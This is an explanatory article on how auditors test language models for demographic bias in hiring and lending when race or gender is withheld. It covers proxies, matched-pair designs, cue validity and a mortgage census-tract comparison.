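# Consistency of language model decisions across demographic settings when protected attributes are withheld

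## What it means to withhold a protected attribute

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are now being used or tested to screen job applicants, assess loans and triage patients. Organisations that use them often remove race, sex or ethnicity from the record first so that decisions can't be based on it. Decisions can still differ between groups, because names, hobbies, postcodes and turns of phrase vary with the removed attribute. Researchers check for such differences by running an *audit*, in which they give the model prepared cases, change a chosen detail and compare the answers.

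Suppose a lender's model receives a mortgage applicant's income, debts and loan amount, with no mention of race, and approves the loan. An auditor then changes the property's location to a district across town where most residents belong to an ethnic minority, keeps the applicant's figures the same, and runs the model again. This time the model denies the loan. If the two districts are alike in everything that affects repayment, a consistent model would have made the same decision both times. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson et al., 2026) reports this kind of comparison on real American applications.

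A *protected attribute* is a characteristic, such as race or sex, that law or policy forbids as a basis for certain decisions. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020) point out in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* that discrimination law lists these characteristics for employment, credit and housing. Elsewhere someone has to choose them, and the choice depends on local history. To *withhold* the attribute means only to leave it unstated for the person being judged. A prompt that withholds an applicant's race can still give the share of minority residents in the applicant's district. A *proxy* is any input that varies with the attribute but isn't the attribute itself. The *demographic setting* is the population suggested by a person's record, neighbourhood, institution, language or location. A *cue* is the detail that an auditor changes, and a *matched pair* is two versions of one case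 that differ only in the cue or only in the setting.

### Fairness through unawareness

The argument for leaving race off an application form is that a decision-maker cannot discriminate on what it never sees. Computer scientists call this *fairness through unawareness*. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines an algorithm as fair in this sense if its decision process makes no explicit use of protected attributes. The rule is attractive because anyone can check it by looking at the list of inputs, and because it stops the crudest discrimination, in which a lender looks up an applicant's race and offers worse terms.

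Withholding a protected attribute guarantees that two people with identical remaining inputs get identical treatment. But Mitchell and colleagues note that there may be no two people with identical inputs. Some people will match in a table with five columns, but almost no one will match on a two-page résumé, so the guarantee would apply to almost no one there.

The other problem with withholding an attribute is that the remaining inputs can reveal it. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) calls this approach "fairness through blindness" and lists ways around it. The paper argues that deleting the fields for sex and sexual preference from a Facebook profile almost surely does not hide that a man is gay, because his male friends' preferences reveal it. It calls this a redundant encoding, and suggests that in long records of online activity the encoding could be "embedded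 holographically in the history", with no single item to delete. The best-known case is the much older practice of redlining. Lenders refused or limited services to whole neighbourhoods, generally because the residents were poor or were people of colour, so they did not have to ask an applicant's race.

A proxy need not be anywhere near that good to matter. Suppose 60% of group A and 20% of group B live in district X. A model approves 50% of applicants from X and 60% of applicants from elsewhere, and within each area it approves members of both groups at the same rate. It never receives anyone's group. Approval then comes to:

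- Group A: 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 60% = 54%
- Group B: 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 60% = 58%

The four-point gap is the product of two differences: how unevenly the groups are spread across the districts (60% minus 20%) and how differently the model treats the districts (60% minus 50%). If all of A and none of B lived in X, the address would identify each person's group, and the gap would be the full ten points. With the figures given, the address is a mediocre predictor of group. If the groups are equal in size, guessing "A" for every resident of X and "B" for everyone else would be right 70% of the time. The gap appears even if the model doesn't guess anyone's group.

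Leaving the attribute out can even create a disparity. Kusner and colleagues describe an insurer that wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one race are also more likely to drive red cars, though they are no more aggressive and crash no more often than anyone else. An insurer that prices on colour alone will overcharge them. In a linear model, the insurer can remove the overcharge by adding race, the attribute it was supposed to withhold, to the regression alongside colour. The regression can then subtract the part of the preference for red cars that is associated with race, and what remains measures aggressive driving.

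Dwork and colleagues make a similar point about selection. If the most talented students in a minority go into engineering while the most talented in the majority go into finance, an organisation that recruits from economics without knowing this will pick the wrong members of the minority, even if it picks the right number.

### Inconsistent cases and unequal averages

The last example shows the difference between two complaints that discussions of bias often conflate. *Individual inconsistency* means that the same case gets different decisions when only an irrelevant detail changes. The *flip rate* measures this as the share of matched pairs whose two versions get different decisions. A *group gap* is a difference in average outcome between two groups or, in an audit, between the two settings that stand for them.

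The model may approve fewer applicants in district X because it uses only income and debt, and residents of X carry more debt. An auditor could then change any applicant's address to or from X without changing the decision. The flip rate would be zero, even though the groups' approval rates would still be 54% and 58%. Alternatively, the model may penalize the address itself, in which case the same four-point gap appears but some decisions change with the postcode. If moving a set of applicants into X lowers their approval rate from 60% to 50%, at least one pair in ten must have flipped. The lender's approval figures by group are the same in both cases, so only matched pairs can distinguish them.

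Decisions can also be inconsistent when there is no gap between the groups. If the address penalty remains but 40% of each group lives in X, both groups come out at 56%, even though some applicants in each are denied loans because of where they live. Flips can also cancel out in the average. If ten pairs in a hundred get a denial only with the X address, and another ten only with the other address, the flip rate is 20% but the average difference is zero.

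In the district example, an auditor who compares the same applicants with addresses inside and outside X will find a gap of ten points under the model that penalises the address. Groups A and B differ by only four points, because many members of A live outside X and some members of B live in it. An audit measures how the model responds to a cue, but how much a group loses also depends on how many of its members carry that cue.

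Dwork and colleagues formalized fairness to individuals as a requirement that people who are similar for the task at hand get similar outcomes. Let *d*(*x*, *y*) be the distance between two people for that task, so that two equally creditworthy loan applicants are at distance zero, and let *M*(*x*) be the system's distribution of outcomes for person *x*. The distance between *M*(*x*) and *M*(*y*) must never exceed *d*(*x*, *y*). They concede that justifying a particular *d* is one of the hardest parts of this approach. A matched pair avoids much of that difficulty because both versions describe the same applicant, so the distance between them is zero if the changed detail is irrelevant. Any difference in the chance of approval then violates the condition.

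Treating similar people alike does not close a gap between groups. In Dwork and colleagues' lending example, a minority makes up 10% of the population, and 90% of its members fall in a cluster with low credit scores, compared with 10% of everyone else. A lender can treat everyone within each cluster alike and still show the worse loan to the whole low-score cluster. Equal rates across groups do not ensure fair treatment of individuals, either. Dwork and colleagues mention firms that know auditors count interviews, so they invite enough minority candidates but take less care to invite the best ones.

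### From fictitious applicants to language models

Real applicants rarely come in matched pairs. Employers also see more of an applicant than researchers do, so when two similar-looking applicants fare differently, the reason may be something missing from the data. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing the pairs. According to *An Experimental Investigation of Age Discrimination in the English Labor Market* (Riach and Rich, 2007), Roger Jowell and Patricia Prescott-Clarke were the first to do this with written job applications, in England in the 1960s, to test for racial discrimination. They held education, skills and experience constant so that only race could separate the two applicants. Some attributes are harder to isolate. Riach and Rich, who were studying age, could not realistically give a 47-year-old waiter the working life of a 27-year-old, so they let experience differ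 and controlled the rest.

Other researchers sent trained pairs of people to interviews, but the members of a pair never match in every respect, and they knew the purpose of the study. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, used only written applications. In 2001 and 2002 they answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés, randomly assigning each a distinctively White or distinctively African-American name. They chose names from Massachusetts birth certificates, then asked people in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctive in the records but not to many of the people they asked. Résumés with White names received callbacks 9.65% of the time and those with African-American names 6.45%, a difference about equal to the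 effect of eight more years of experience.

They also randomised the addresses, so this research was using neighbourhood as a cue two decades before anyone tested it on a chatbot. A wealthier or Whiter neighbourhood raised the callback rate, but no more for African-American names than for White ones.

Their results by employer show both complaints. Employers treated the two sets of names equally in 88% of advertisements, mostly by calling back no applicants. They favoured White names in 8.4% and African-American names in 3.5%. Treatment was unequal in almost 12% of advertisements, while the gap between the two rates was just under five percentage points. Some of that 12% must be due to chance, since the résumés sent to each employer differed in more than the name.

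An employer would notice the same résumé arriving under two names, but a language model keeps no memory between separate calls, so an auditor can send it both versions of thousands of cases and use each case as its own control. Audits of this kind date from about 2023, when *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested a model on 70 types of yes-or-no decision. They share a limit with matched job applications, which measure discrimination only at the first stage of hiring, according to IZA World of Labor's *Correspondence testing studies*. An audit of a model likewise measures only the model's answer, before a recruiter or loan officer acts on it.

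### Why text leaves more proxies than a table

Unawareness was designed for tables, where the protected attribute and each suspected proxy have their own columns, which an analyst can test or delete one at a time. Language models process résumés, medical notes and letters, where the same information has no fixed place. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) note that software can strip names, nationalities or declared languages by rule because they are discrete fields, but community work and interests run through whole sentences, so removing them means cutting the passage. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), models could recover ethnicity and gender from anonymised résumés, mainly using languages to infer ethnicity and activities to infer gender.

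Models can often infer a patient's race from clinical notes even after explicit mentions of it are removed. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) deleted the words that identify patients as Black or White from over four million nursing notes from two hospitals, in Boston and New York. For the New York notes, they also removed area codes, neighbourhoods and hospitals that could indicate race. They then trained classifiers to tell Black from White patients. The best scored 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. The score is the chance that the classifier correctly ranks a randomly chosen pair of patients, one from each group, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The 42 physicians they surveyed could not identify race accurately from the same redacted notes.

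Some of the clues to a patient's race were medical, such as sickle cell anaemia or asthma, and others came from how nurses wrote. Nurses mentioned bruising and redness more for White patients, and used "husband" more often for married White women than for married Black women. A list of fields to redact would probably not include a word like "husband". Adding to one note that the family was "loving and caring" changed a classifier's prediction from Black to White. When the researchers removed the strongest predictors, a classifier still did well above chance.

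These classifiers were trained for the purpose on thousands of labelled patients, so they show that the information is in the notes, but not whether a general-purpose model picks it up. Whether it does varies with the attribute and the text. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) examined German résumés written by language models. It found that gender was still easy to recover after anonymisation and gender-neutral rewording, from innocuous words such as *Sport* and *ergebnisorientiert* (results-oriented), while ethnicity left only a weak trace. Ordinary prose can reveal even less. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026), the model Claude guessed the race of social-media users from their posts and was right 79% of the time, the same score it would have got by always answering "White". It recognised nearly all the White users but did about as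 well as chance on everyone else.

A model that can name the group does not necessarily treat it differently. Chen and Xiao gave nine models résumés with identical language entries, and on average the models named the intended ethnic or cultural background in about three-quarters of cases. When models scored the same résumés against job descriptions, any common difference between minority and Anglo versions was less than 0.13 points out of 100.

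## Choosing cues and testing what a redacted record still reveals

To audit a redacted record, the auditor takes it in the exact form the model will receive, lists everything that survives redaction, and considers whether each item varies with the protected attribute. A redacted résumé usually still shows schools, languages, clubs and charity work, and keeps its original style. The list alone can expose a gap in the redaction. The Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (2026) reports an experiment in which most models picked women slightly more often than men for promotions, university places and loans. Deleting the gender field reduced the difference but didn't eliminate it, probably because the candidates still had gendered names.

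The auditor then gives the redacted record to a model and asks it to name the attribute. The record's *recoverability* is how often the model succeeds. This test should use the model that will make the decisions, since models differ in what they pick up. It should also let the model answer that it can't tell, because otherwise some of its successes will be blind guesses.

### Which details reveal the group

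*Small Changes, Big Impact* applied such a test to résumés for jobs in Singapore. The researchers collected 100 job descriptions and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write one résumé for each. They told it to give every candidate small weaknesses, such as slightly too little experience, so that scores could rise as well as fall. They then added a section with four lines, for languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. One version for a Chinese man lists English and Mandarin, a robotics club, repairing electronics as a volunteer and building custom PCs. One for a Malay woman lists English and Malay, Malay dance, teaching traditional dance to children and performing at weddings. The versions covered four ethnic groups (Chinese, Malay, Indian and Caucasian) and two genders, with five variations of each combination. Each job therefore had 40 marked résumés plus the original without the extra section,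 for a total of 4,100.

The researchers measured recoverability with *F1*, a score that combines two rates. Suppose 100 résumés carry Malay markers, and a model labels 80 résumés Malay, 60 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of its Malay labels that are right, is 60/80, or 0.75. Its recall, the share of the Malay résumés that it finds, is 60/100, or 0.6. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

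F1 = (2 × 0.75 × 0.6) / (0.75 + 0.6) = 0.67

The researchers calculated F1 for each group and averaged the scores, so every group counted equally. A perfect score is 1. A model that labeled every résumé as Chinese would get 0.4 for that group and zero for the other three, an average of 0.1.

Models scored between 0.925 and 0.997 for ethnicity and between 0.911 and 0.980 for gender. The prompt helped them by asking for a best guess based on stereotypes and giving the example of a rugby player who knows Italian and Spanish, with the answer "Caucasian" and "Male". The scores show what a model can infer when asked, which may be more than it infers while screening applicants.

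People recognised the markers too. Thirty-two professionals recruited through a public-sector organisation in Singapore saw the four lines one at a time. Before seeing any of them, they declined to name an ethnicity in 87.5% of cases. With all four in view, they declined in only 3.8% and never mistook one ethnicity for another. Their F1 for gender was 0.96, but that figure must leave out the 22.5% of cases in which they declined to answer, since otherwise recall could not exceed 0.775. So unlike the redacted nursing notes, whose cues physicians missed, these résumés gave a model little that a human recruiter would miss.

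The researchers removed one category at a time, always in the same order, to find out which lines mattered. The results for Gemini 3 Flash are below.

| Lines left on the résumé | F1 for ethnicity | F1 for gender |
|---|---|---|
| Languages, activities, volunteering, hobbies | 0.972 | 0.980 |
| Languages, activities, volunteering | about 0.97–0.99 | 0.861 |
| Languages, activities | about 0.97–0.99 | 0.774 |
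| Languages | about 0.97–0.99 | 0.474 |
| None | 0.130 | 0.472 |

The results support the researchers' conclusion about gender well, because F1 falls at each step until only languages are left, and languages add almost nothing. Chen and Xiao pointed out a gap in the evidence for the researchers' conclusion that ethnicity comes mainly from languages. Languages were always removed last, so the model never had to infer ethnicity from the other three lines alone.

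Suppose a résumé lists Malay as a language and mentions volunteering at a mosque, and either line is enough to suggest the group. If the auditor deletes the mosque line first, F1 stays high because the language is still there. F1 then collapses when the language is deleted too, which makes it look as though only the language revealed the group. Deleting the lines in the opposite order would make it look as though only the mosque did. An auditor can avoid this problem by testing every combination of categories, and with four categories there are only sixteen.

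Chen and Xiao tested the other lines without language cues, using résumés for professional jobs in Sydney. They wrote 20 base résumés and listed only English as a language in every version. The versions differed only in sentences about community involvement, activities and interests, which suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. Some cues were explicit, some referred to a community and some were subtle. The models could also answer that they couldn't determine the background.

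The recovery rate was 0.757 overall but depended heavily on the cue. All nine models scored 1.000 with explicit cues, but their rates ranged from 0.086 to 0.690 with subtle ones. An audit that used only explicit cues would have missed these differences between models. Even with subtle cues, the models often named a particular group when they could have abstained.

The Australian result is more relevant than the Singapore one to an employer that plans to delete only the language line. It suggests that the deletion won't be enough if applicants mention their communities. Neither study shows how often real applicants do, because the researchers wrote the cues themselves, and the Singapore team deliberately drew on stereotypes. An employer could learn more by redacting old applications from people who had disclosed their ethnicity and running the same test on those.

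Applicants who let a language model write their résumé may also unknowingly add clues. *Automating Inequality?*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in November 2026, examined 35,280 résumés that six models wrote for 98 occupations, with gender assigned at random in the prompts. After the researchers removed direct references to gender, a classifier still identified the assigned gender with 81% accuracy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026). Guessing would be right half the time if the prompts were evenly split between men and women.

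Stanford Graduate School of Business describes an experiment that shows what such clues can look like. ChatGPT invented work histories for hypothetical women that made them seem younger and less experienced than the men. Redacting gender would not correct that, because the invented work history would remain. In the PNAS experiments, giving the models more specific details of education and experience reduced some of the differences in what they wrote.

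### How small differences in scores affect a shortlist

A model that can name an applicant's group may still rate every group the same, so *Small Changes, Big Impact* also tested the hiring decisions of 18 models. In one test, a model compared a marked résumé with the original and either chose the stronger candidate or declared a tie. Each pair appeared in both orders. The *win rate* is the average score, counting a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0.

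A model unaffected by the extra section would give every group a win rate of 0.5. In the 50 jobs that employ men and women in roughly equal numbers, the Chinese versions averaged 0.648, the Caucasian 0.608, the Malay 0.593 and the Indian 0.580. All four exceed 0.5, so the models tended to choose a résumé with the extra section, whichever group it suggested. The difference of about 0.07 between the highest and lowest groups is the sign of ethnic bias, and it was about half as large in occupations where men or women predominate.

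In the other test, the models scored each résumé separately from 1 to 100. A group's *top-score rate* is the share of jobs in which a résumé from that group received the highest score given to any of the 41 versions. Since the candidates for a job were equally qualified, all 41 should have tied, and every group should have had a rate of 100%. The average rate was about 30%, but the best and worst groups within a model were only six percentage points apart, so most of the shortfall affected all the groups. The scores were unstable when irrelevant text changed, which is a fault in a screening tool but a different one from favouring an ethnic group.

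Chinese men had the best average rank among the eight groups, both when models compared résumés and when they scored them one at a time. Indian candidates did worst in the comparisons, and Malay women did worst in the scoring. Men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups in the scoring, but in the comparisons Indian and Malay women ranked above men of the same ethnicity.

The extra lines might be relevant to the job. A manager could reasonably prefer an engineer who had led a robotics club, for example. The researchers therefore repeated the comparisons on four models, adding only a language line to the résumés. The Chinese version won most often in all four, but the gap between the best and worst groups varied from 0.008 for Mistral Small to 0.133 for GPT-5 mini. Hobbies are therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but the language lines might still have been relevant. The researchers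 had excluded jobs that required a particular language, but Mandarin might be useful even in other jobs in a country where about three-quarters of residents are Chinese. The Caucasian versions also listed two European languages besides English, while most of the others listed one additional language.

Chen and Xiao's upper bound of 0.13 points out of 100 on any common difference in scores can be consistent with the Singapore result, because a model can give two groups nearly the same average score but give one of them the top score much more often.

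Suppose a model scores résumés for 100 jobs and gives every version 78, except that the Malay version gets 77 in ten of the jobs. The Malay average is 77.9 and everyone else's is 78, a 0.1-point difference that is within Chen and Xiao's bound. But if the employer interviews only the top scorers, the Malay candidate misses ten interviews by one point each. The average doesn't show this because it gives a point at the cutoff the same weight as a point anywhere else. Scores may also move by a point when nothing in the résumé has changed. *Humanless Resources?*, Privacy International's investigation of two recruitment platforms, found that the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts.

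Chen and Xiao did calculate a top-score rate as well, but with 20 base résumés each one moves the rate by five points. The confidence intervals were very wide, and the order of the groups changed from model to model. They also asked for a yes-or-no shortlisting decision, and most models shortlisted everyone. So their experiment rules out a large common shift in scores, but it could easily have missed a six-point difference in top-score rates like the one in Singapore. The studies also used different models, countries and ethnic groups, and any of these could account for part of the disagreement. (Their head-to-head comparisons depended heavily on whether the model was free to declare a tie.)

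In the PNAS study, a small difference in scores mattered at a cutoff. Carlos Carrasco Farré, a professor at Toulouse Business School, discussed the study's results in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026). In the most segregated occupations, the gender difference in scores was about 2.7%. In occupations where fewer than 10% of workers are women, a woman's chance of passing the first screening was 4.8 percentage points lower.

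The models penalised women in occupations where women are a minority and men in occupations where men are. These effects cancelled out, so the average gender gap across all occupations was close to zero. Carrasco Farré argues that this explains why earlier studies contradicted each other, and that auditors should examine one occupation at a time. These screening results don't measure how much the leftover wording affected decisions, because the experiments signalled gender with names or direct statements. Bot Mutiny notes that those two cues didn't always produce the same pattern.

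The outcome an auditor chooses to measure can reverse the finding. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a model was more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, and rated her as more qualified, but recommended paying her less. An audit of hiring alone would have found a bias towards women and missed the bias towards men in pay.

### Whether cues for the same group are interchangeable

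An auditor who changes a name and finds a difference has shown that the model responds to names. To call this an effect of race, the auditor must assume that the name stands for race and not something that comes with it, such as social class. This is a question of *construct validity*, or whether a measure captures what it is supposed to measure. If the name does capture race, other cues for the same group should lead to similar conclusions.

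Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, found that different cues for the same group often lead to different conclusions about a model's bias. They sent 14.8 million prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2, asking for advice about health, salaries and the law in situations where the user's race and gender shouldn't affect the answer. Besides stating the user's race directly, they used three cues that signal race while withholding it: a first name, an earlier conversation with a user from the group, and African American Vernacular English.

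Researchers measured how far each cue shifted a model's answer to each prompt from its answer with no cue. They then checked whether different cues shifted the same answers in the same way. Two different lists of Black names had almost identical effects, with a correlation of about 0.99. Names and direct statements correlated at 0.84, but dialect correlated with the other cues at only about 0.49. When the kind of cue stayed the same and the race changed, the correlation was about 0.98, so the models' answers depended more on the kind of cue than on the race it signalled.

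The choice of cue also affected which race appeared to do better. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues gave clear differences in opposite directions. The same happened for gender in eight of the nine. An auditor who used a single cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the difference in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. Most of the disagreements about race came from dialect and earlier conversations, while names usually gave the same direction as the majority. The majority isn't necessarily right. With millions of prompts, even very small differences can be statistically clear, so some of these reversals may have little practical importance.

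The models rarely identified a user's race from some cues. When asked to identify the user's race, with "Unknown" as an option, GPT-5.2 recognised 99.3% of Black users from a direct statement, between 8.6% and 35.6% from a name, depending on the list, and 9.7% from dialect. The rate from earlier conversations was below 2% in every model. The cues also changed the text in ways unrelated to race. Dialect lowered a prompt's reading level and an earlier conversation raised it, and reading level predicted the models' answers in all nine combinations.

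Cues to a group may affect a model's answers even when the model fails to name the group. OLMo 2 never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, so it would have passed an audit that tested only recoverability, but its answers differed more between dialect and standard English than those of the other two models. It seems to have responded to the wording without classifying the user.

Recoverability still helps explain an effect once the auditor has found one. On salary questions, GPT-5.2 suggested about $1,200 more to users it guessed were Black than to users it guessed were White. The race the cue was meant to signal made no significant difference once the researchers had accounted for the model's guess. If the model rarely makes the intended guess, a null result may only mean that the cue was too weak.

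Different cues to the same attribute can shift a model's advice in the same direction. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) compared salary advice for equivalent male and female candidates. Men received higher recommendations whether the prompt stated the candidate's gender or only suggested it with a name. With names, all four models favoured men, but the gap ranged from $1,594 for Llama 3.3 70B to $15,915 for Claude, so the average of $5,820 is a poor guide to either model.

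Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several cues that real users would produce, and reporting the result for each cue as well as the range. They also recommend checking beforehand how strongly each cue signals the group, how it changes the language of the prompt and what other social attributes it suggests. Bertrand and Mullainathan did some of this by asking people what race each name suggested. An audit of a language model needs to ask the model the same question, because a name that signals race to people may signal it only weakly to the model.

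### Names in older and newer models

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, used names to compare 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They created pairs of candidates with the same education, work history, age and gender, and gave one a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Using real American job advertisements, they asked each model whether to advance each candidate to a phone interview, and repeated this for 24,024 pairs.

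GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, had a yes rate 2.12 percentage points higher for White names than for Black names, slightly more than the 1.6-point gap in an earlier field experiment at 108 large American companies. Of the other 13 models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine results would not remain significant after correcting for the number of models tested. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 newer models with gender results favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

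Gao and colleagues suggest that the change came from post-training, the stage at which developers adapt a model to human preferences. They suggest that post-training first pushed models past neutrality and then, as the methods improved, back towards it. OpenAI's models fit this pattern: GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured White names, GPT-4o mini favoured Black names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4 mini showed no significant gap. But the evidence for a general change since 2023 includes only one model from that year, and the experiment didn't compare any model before and after post-training.

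The gaps are also much smaller than the share of decisions that changed. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the two candidates different answers in 5.8% of pairs, 953 times in favour of the White name and 443 times in favour of the Black one. Llama 3.1 8B, which had the largest gap in favour of Black names, had a flip rate of about 15%, but the gap was only three points, so many of its flips must have favoured White names. If the names conveyed only race, most flips should go in one direction, so the models were probably also reacting to particular names.

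VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes a similar experiment that reached a different conclusion. Across about 361,000 invented résumés, leading models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men. Gao and colleagues report a single racial gap for each model, with men and women combined. A model that favoured Black women and disadvantaged Black men could show no gap in that figure, so it is worth reporting each combination of race and gender separately.

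The newer models that showed no gap may treat Black and White candidates equally, or they may not associate these names strongly with race. Gao and colleagues took the names from earlier studies of human employers and don't report asking the models what race each name suggested. In Tonneau and colleagues' tests, which used other lists of names, GPT-5.2 failed to identify most of the Black users as Black from their names.

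A test of names has a more basic limitation for an employer that redacts résumés, because names are usually the first thing it removes. GPT-5.4 mini's equal treatment of Black and White names doesn't show how it would treat a Tamil speaker or a mosque volunteer whose name it never receives. The Singapore study included several models from 2025, well after the shift that Gao and colleagues describe, and the lowest ranks still went mostly to Malay and Indian candidates.

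## Changing the neighbourhood or the employer around the same applicant

Names, languages and hobbies describe the applicant. A lender's file also describes the district where the house is, and a hiring prompt usually includes the employer's name and its instructions for choosing candidates. An auditor can change the information about the district or employer while keeping the text about the applicant the same.

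Auditors need to choose the surroundings as carefully as the résumé. Suppose an auditor moves a loan application from a poor district with mostly Black residents to a rich one with mostly White residents, and the model switches from denial to approval. The model may have responded to the wealth, since house prices and local jobs affect whether a lender gets its money back. The two districts should therefore differ in racial makeup but match on anything that affects repayment or resale. But an auditor who matched them on everything that varies with race would have nothing left to test.

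An employer's name doesn't hint at a candidate's race, so testing its effect needs a different comparison. The auditor measures the gap between the same matched pair of candidates twice, first with a bare prompt and then with the employer's details added. If a model selects 81% of Black candidates and 80% of White ones for interview with the bare prompt, but 61% and 50% with the details, the finding is that the gap grew from one percentage point to eleven.

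### One mortgage application in two neighbourhoods

Agarwal and colleagues built their mortgage comparison from records that American lenders file under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. They took 2023 applications for conventional home-purchase loans in California, Georgia, Illinois, New York and Texas, and kept only those the lender had denied with a stated reason. Each application came from a census tract (a small statistical area) whose population was at least half Black, at least half Hispanic or at least 30% Asian.

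For each application, they chose the mostly White tract in the same metropolitan area whose income, relative to the area's median, was closest to the original tract's. They dropped the application if the closest match was more than 10% away, which left 8,373 pairs.

Each model received the applicant's income, the loan amount, the debt-to-income ratio and the loan-to-value ratio, along with the tract's minority population percentage and its income relative to the metropolitan area. Only the two tract figures differed within a pair. The model had to approve or deny the loan and, for a denial, choose reasons from the nine standard codes that lenders report. Four small open models evaluated every pair: Llama 3.1 8B, a version of it adapted for finance called Llama-Open-Finance-8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B.

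Agarwal and colleagues compared denial rates in 15 combinations of state and minority group, using McNemar's test to check whether decision changes in one direction outnumbered those in the other. Llama 3.1 8B denied the minority-tract version significantly more often in all 15, by 12 percentage points on average. The largest gap was 20.6 points, for Hispanic tracts in New York. The model denied 54.7% of those applications with the original tract and 34.0% with the White one, so changing the tract changed the decision for at least a fifth of them.

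The finance model's average gap was 8.8 points, with significant gaps in 13 combinations, so training on financial text did not remove the problem. Qwen's average was 4.1 points, with 11 significant gaps. Mistral's average was 0.6 points, with two significant gaps, both for Black tracts: 1.3 points in Georgia and 2.3 points in Illinois. In the three models with clear effects, the gaps were larger for Black and Hispanic tracts than for Asian ones.

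### The reasons for a denial

Mistral would have passed an audit that counted only approvals and denials. But when it denied both versions of an application, it usually gave more reasons for the minority-tract version. For Hispanic tracts in New York, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons, compared with 2.56 for the White tracts. It also chose the code "Other" in 51.3% of the denials for those Hispanic tracts and 7.7% of the denials for the White tracts. These percentages are based on few cases, since Mistral denied only about 78 of the 373 applications in that combination, but "Other" was significantly more common for minority tracts in 11 of the 15 combinations.

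An applicant who is told that their debts are too high can pay some off before applying again, but the code "Other" gives them nothing to fix or dispute. American lending rules require lenders to state the specific principal reasons for a denial, and Agarwal and colleagues argue that an unexplained "Other" comes close to breaking those rules.

Some of the more specific reasons had no basis in the application. Llama 3.1 8B cited insufficient collateral more often for the minority tract in 13 of the 15 combinations, although the loan-to-value ratio was the same in both versions. The finance model cited credit history more often in seven combinations, but the prompt contained no credit information.

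One possible defence of the models is that they had learned something real about how lenders judge these districts. Agarwal and colleagues could check this because each record included the real lender's reasons. They measured the overlap by dividing the number of reason codes that both the model and the lender used by the number that either used. If the model chose collateral and cash, and the lender chose collateral and credit history, the overlap would be one third.

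The average overlap was between 0.21 and 0.40. In three of the models, it was 0.01 to 0.02 lower on average for the minority-tract version. These differences are tiny, but they count against the defence, because the lender had judged the application with its minority tract. A model that had learned the lender's reasons should have matched them better on that version.

### Instructions to ignore the neighbourhood

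Agarwal and colleagues repeated the whole test with three instructions against bias. One required the model to make fair decisions that complied with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the American law against discrimination in lending. Another stated that the minority percentage and other tract characteristics must not influence the decision or the reasons. The last gave the model the role of a fair-lending examiner and described any influence from neighbourhood demographics as illegal. The average denial gaps, in percentage points, were:

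| Model | No instruction | Ignore the tract | Obey the law | Act as examiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 10.3 | 14.1 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 6.8 | 3.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.8 |

The instruction to ignore the tract halved the gap in Llama 3.1 8B but barely reduced it in the finance model built on Llama. The examiner role widened the gap in three of the four models. Changes of half a point probably mean little, because each average gives the 15 combinations equal weight, so the 44 applications from Black tracts in California count as much as the 1,690 from Hispanic tracts there.

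The instructions also changed the reasons the four models gave. With no instruction, "Other" was significantly more common for the minority tract in 20 of the 60 combinations of model, state and group. This rose to 35 with the instruction to obey the law and 29 with the examiner role. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that models may respond to fairness instructions by becoming less specific. Their detailed results don't support that for the instruction to ignore the tract, which reduced the number to 15. But with that instruction, Llama 3.1 8B began to cite credit history more often for minority tracts in ten of its 15 combinations, where it had shown no such difference before.

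### Weak points in the mortgage comparison

The prompt withheld the applicant's race but stated the tract's minority percentage. The experiment therefore measures how a model responds to that number, not whether it would recognise a minority district from a street name or postcode. A model that saw only an address might show a smaller gap or none. A lender could delete the percentage from the prompt, which would be more reliable than instructing the model to ignore it.

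The tract's income changed along with the minority percentage, within the 10% tolerance. Small random differences would cancel out over thousands of pairs. But if the closest White tract was usually a little richer, income would explain part of the gap, and Agarwal and colleagues don't report whether it was. A difference of a few percent in tract income seems unlikely to account for a gap of 20 points, though it could account for some of the smaller gaps. An auditor can separate the effects of income and minority percentage by running four versions of each application, one for each combination of the two incomes and two percentages.

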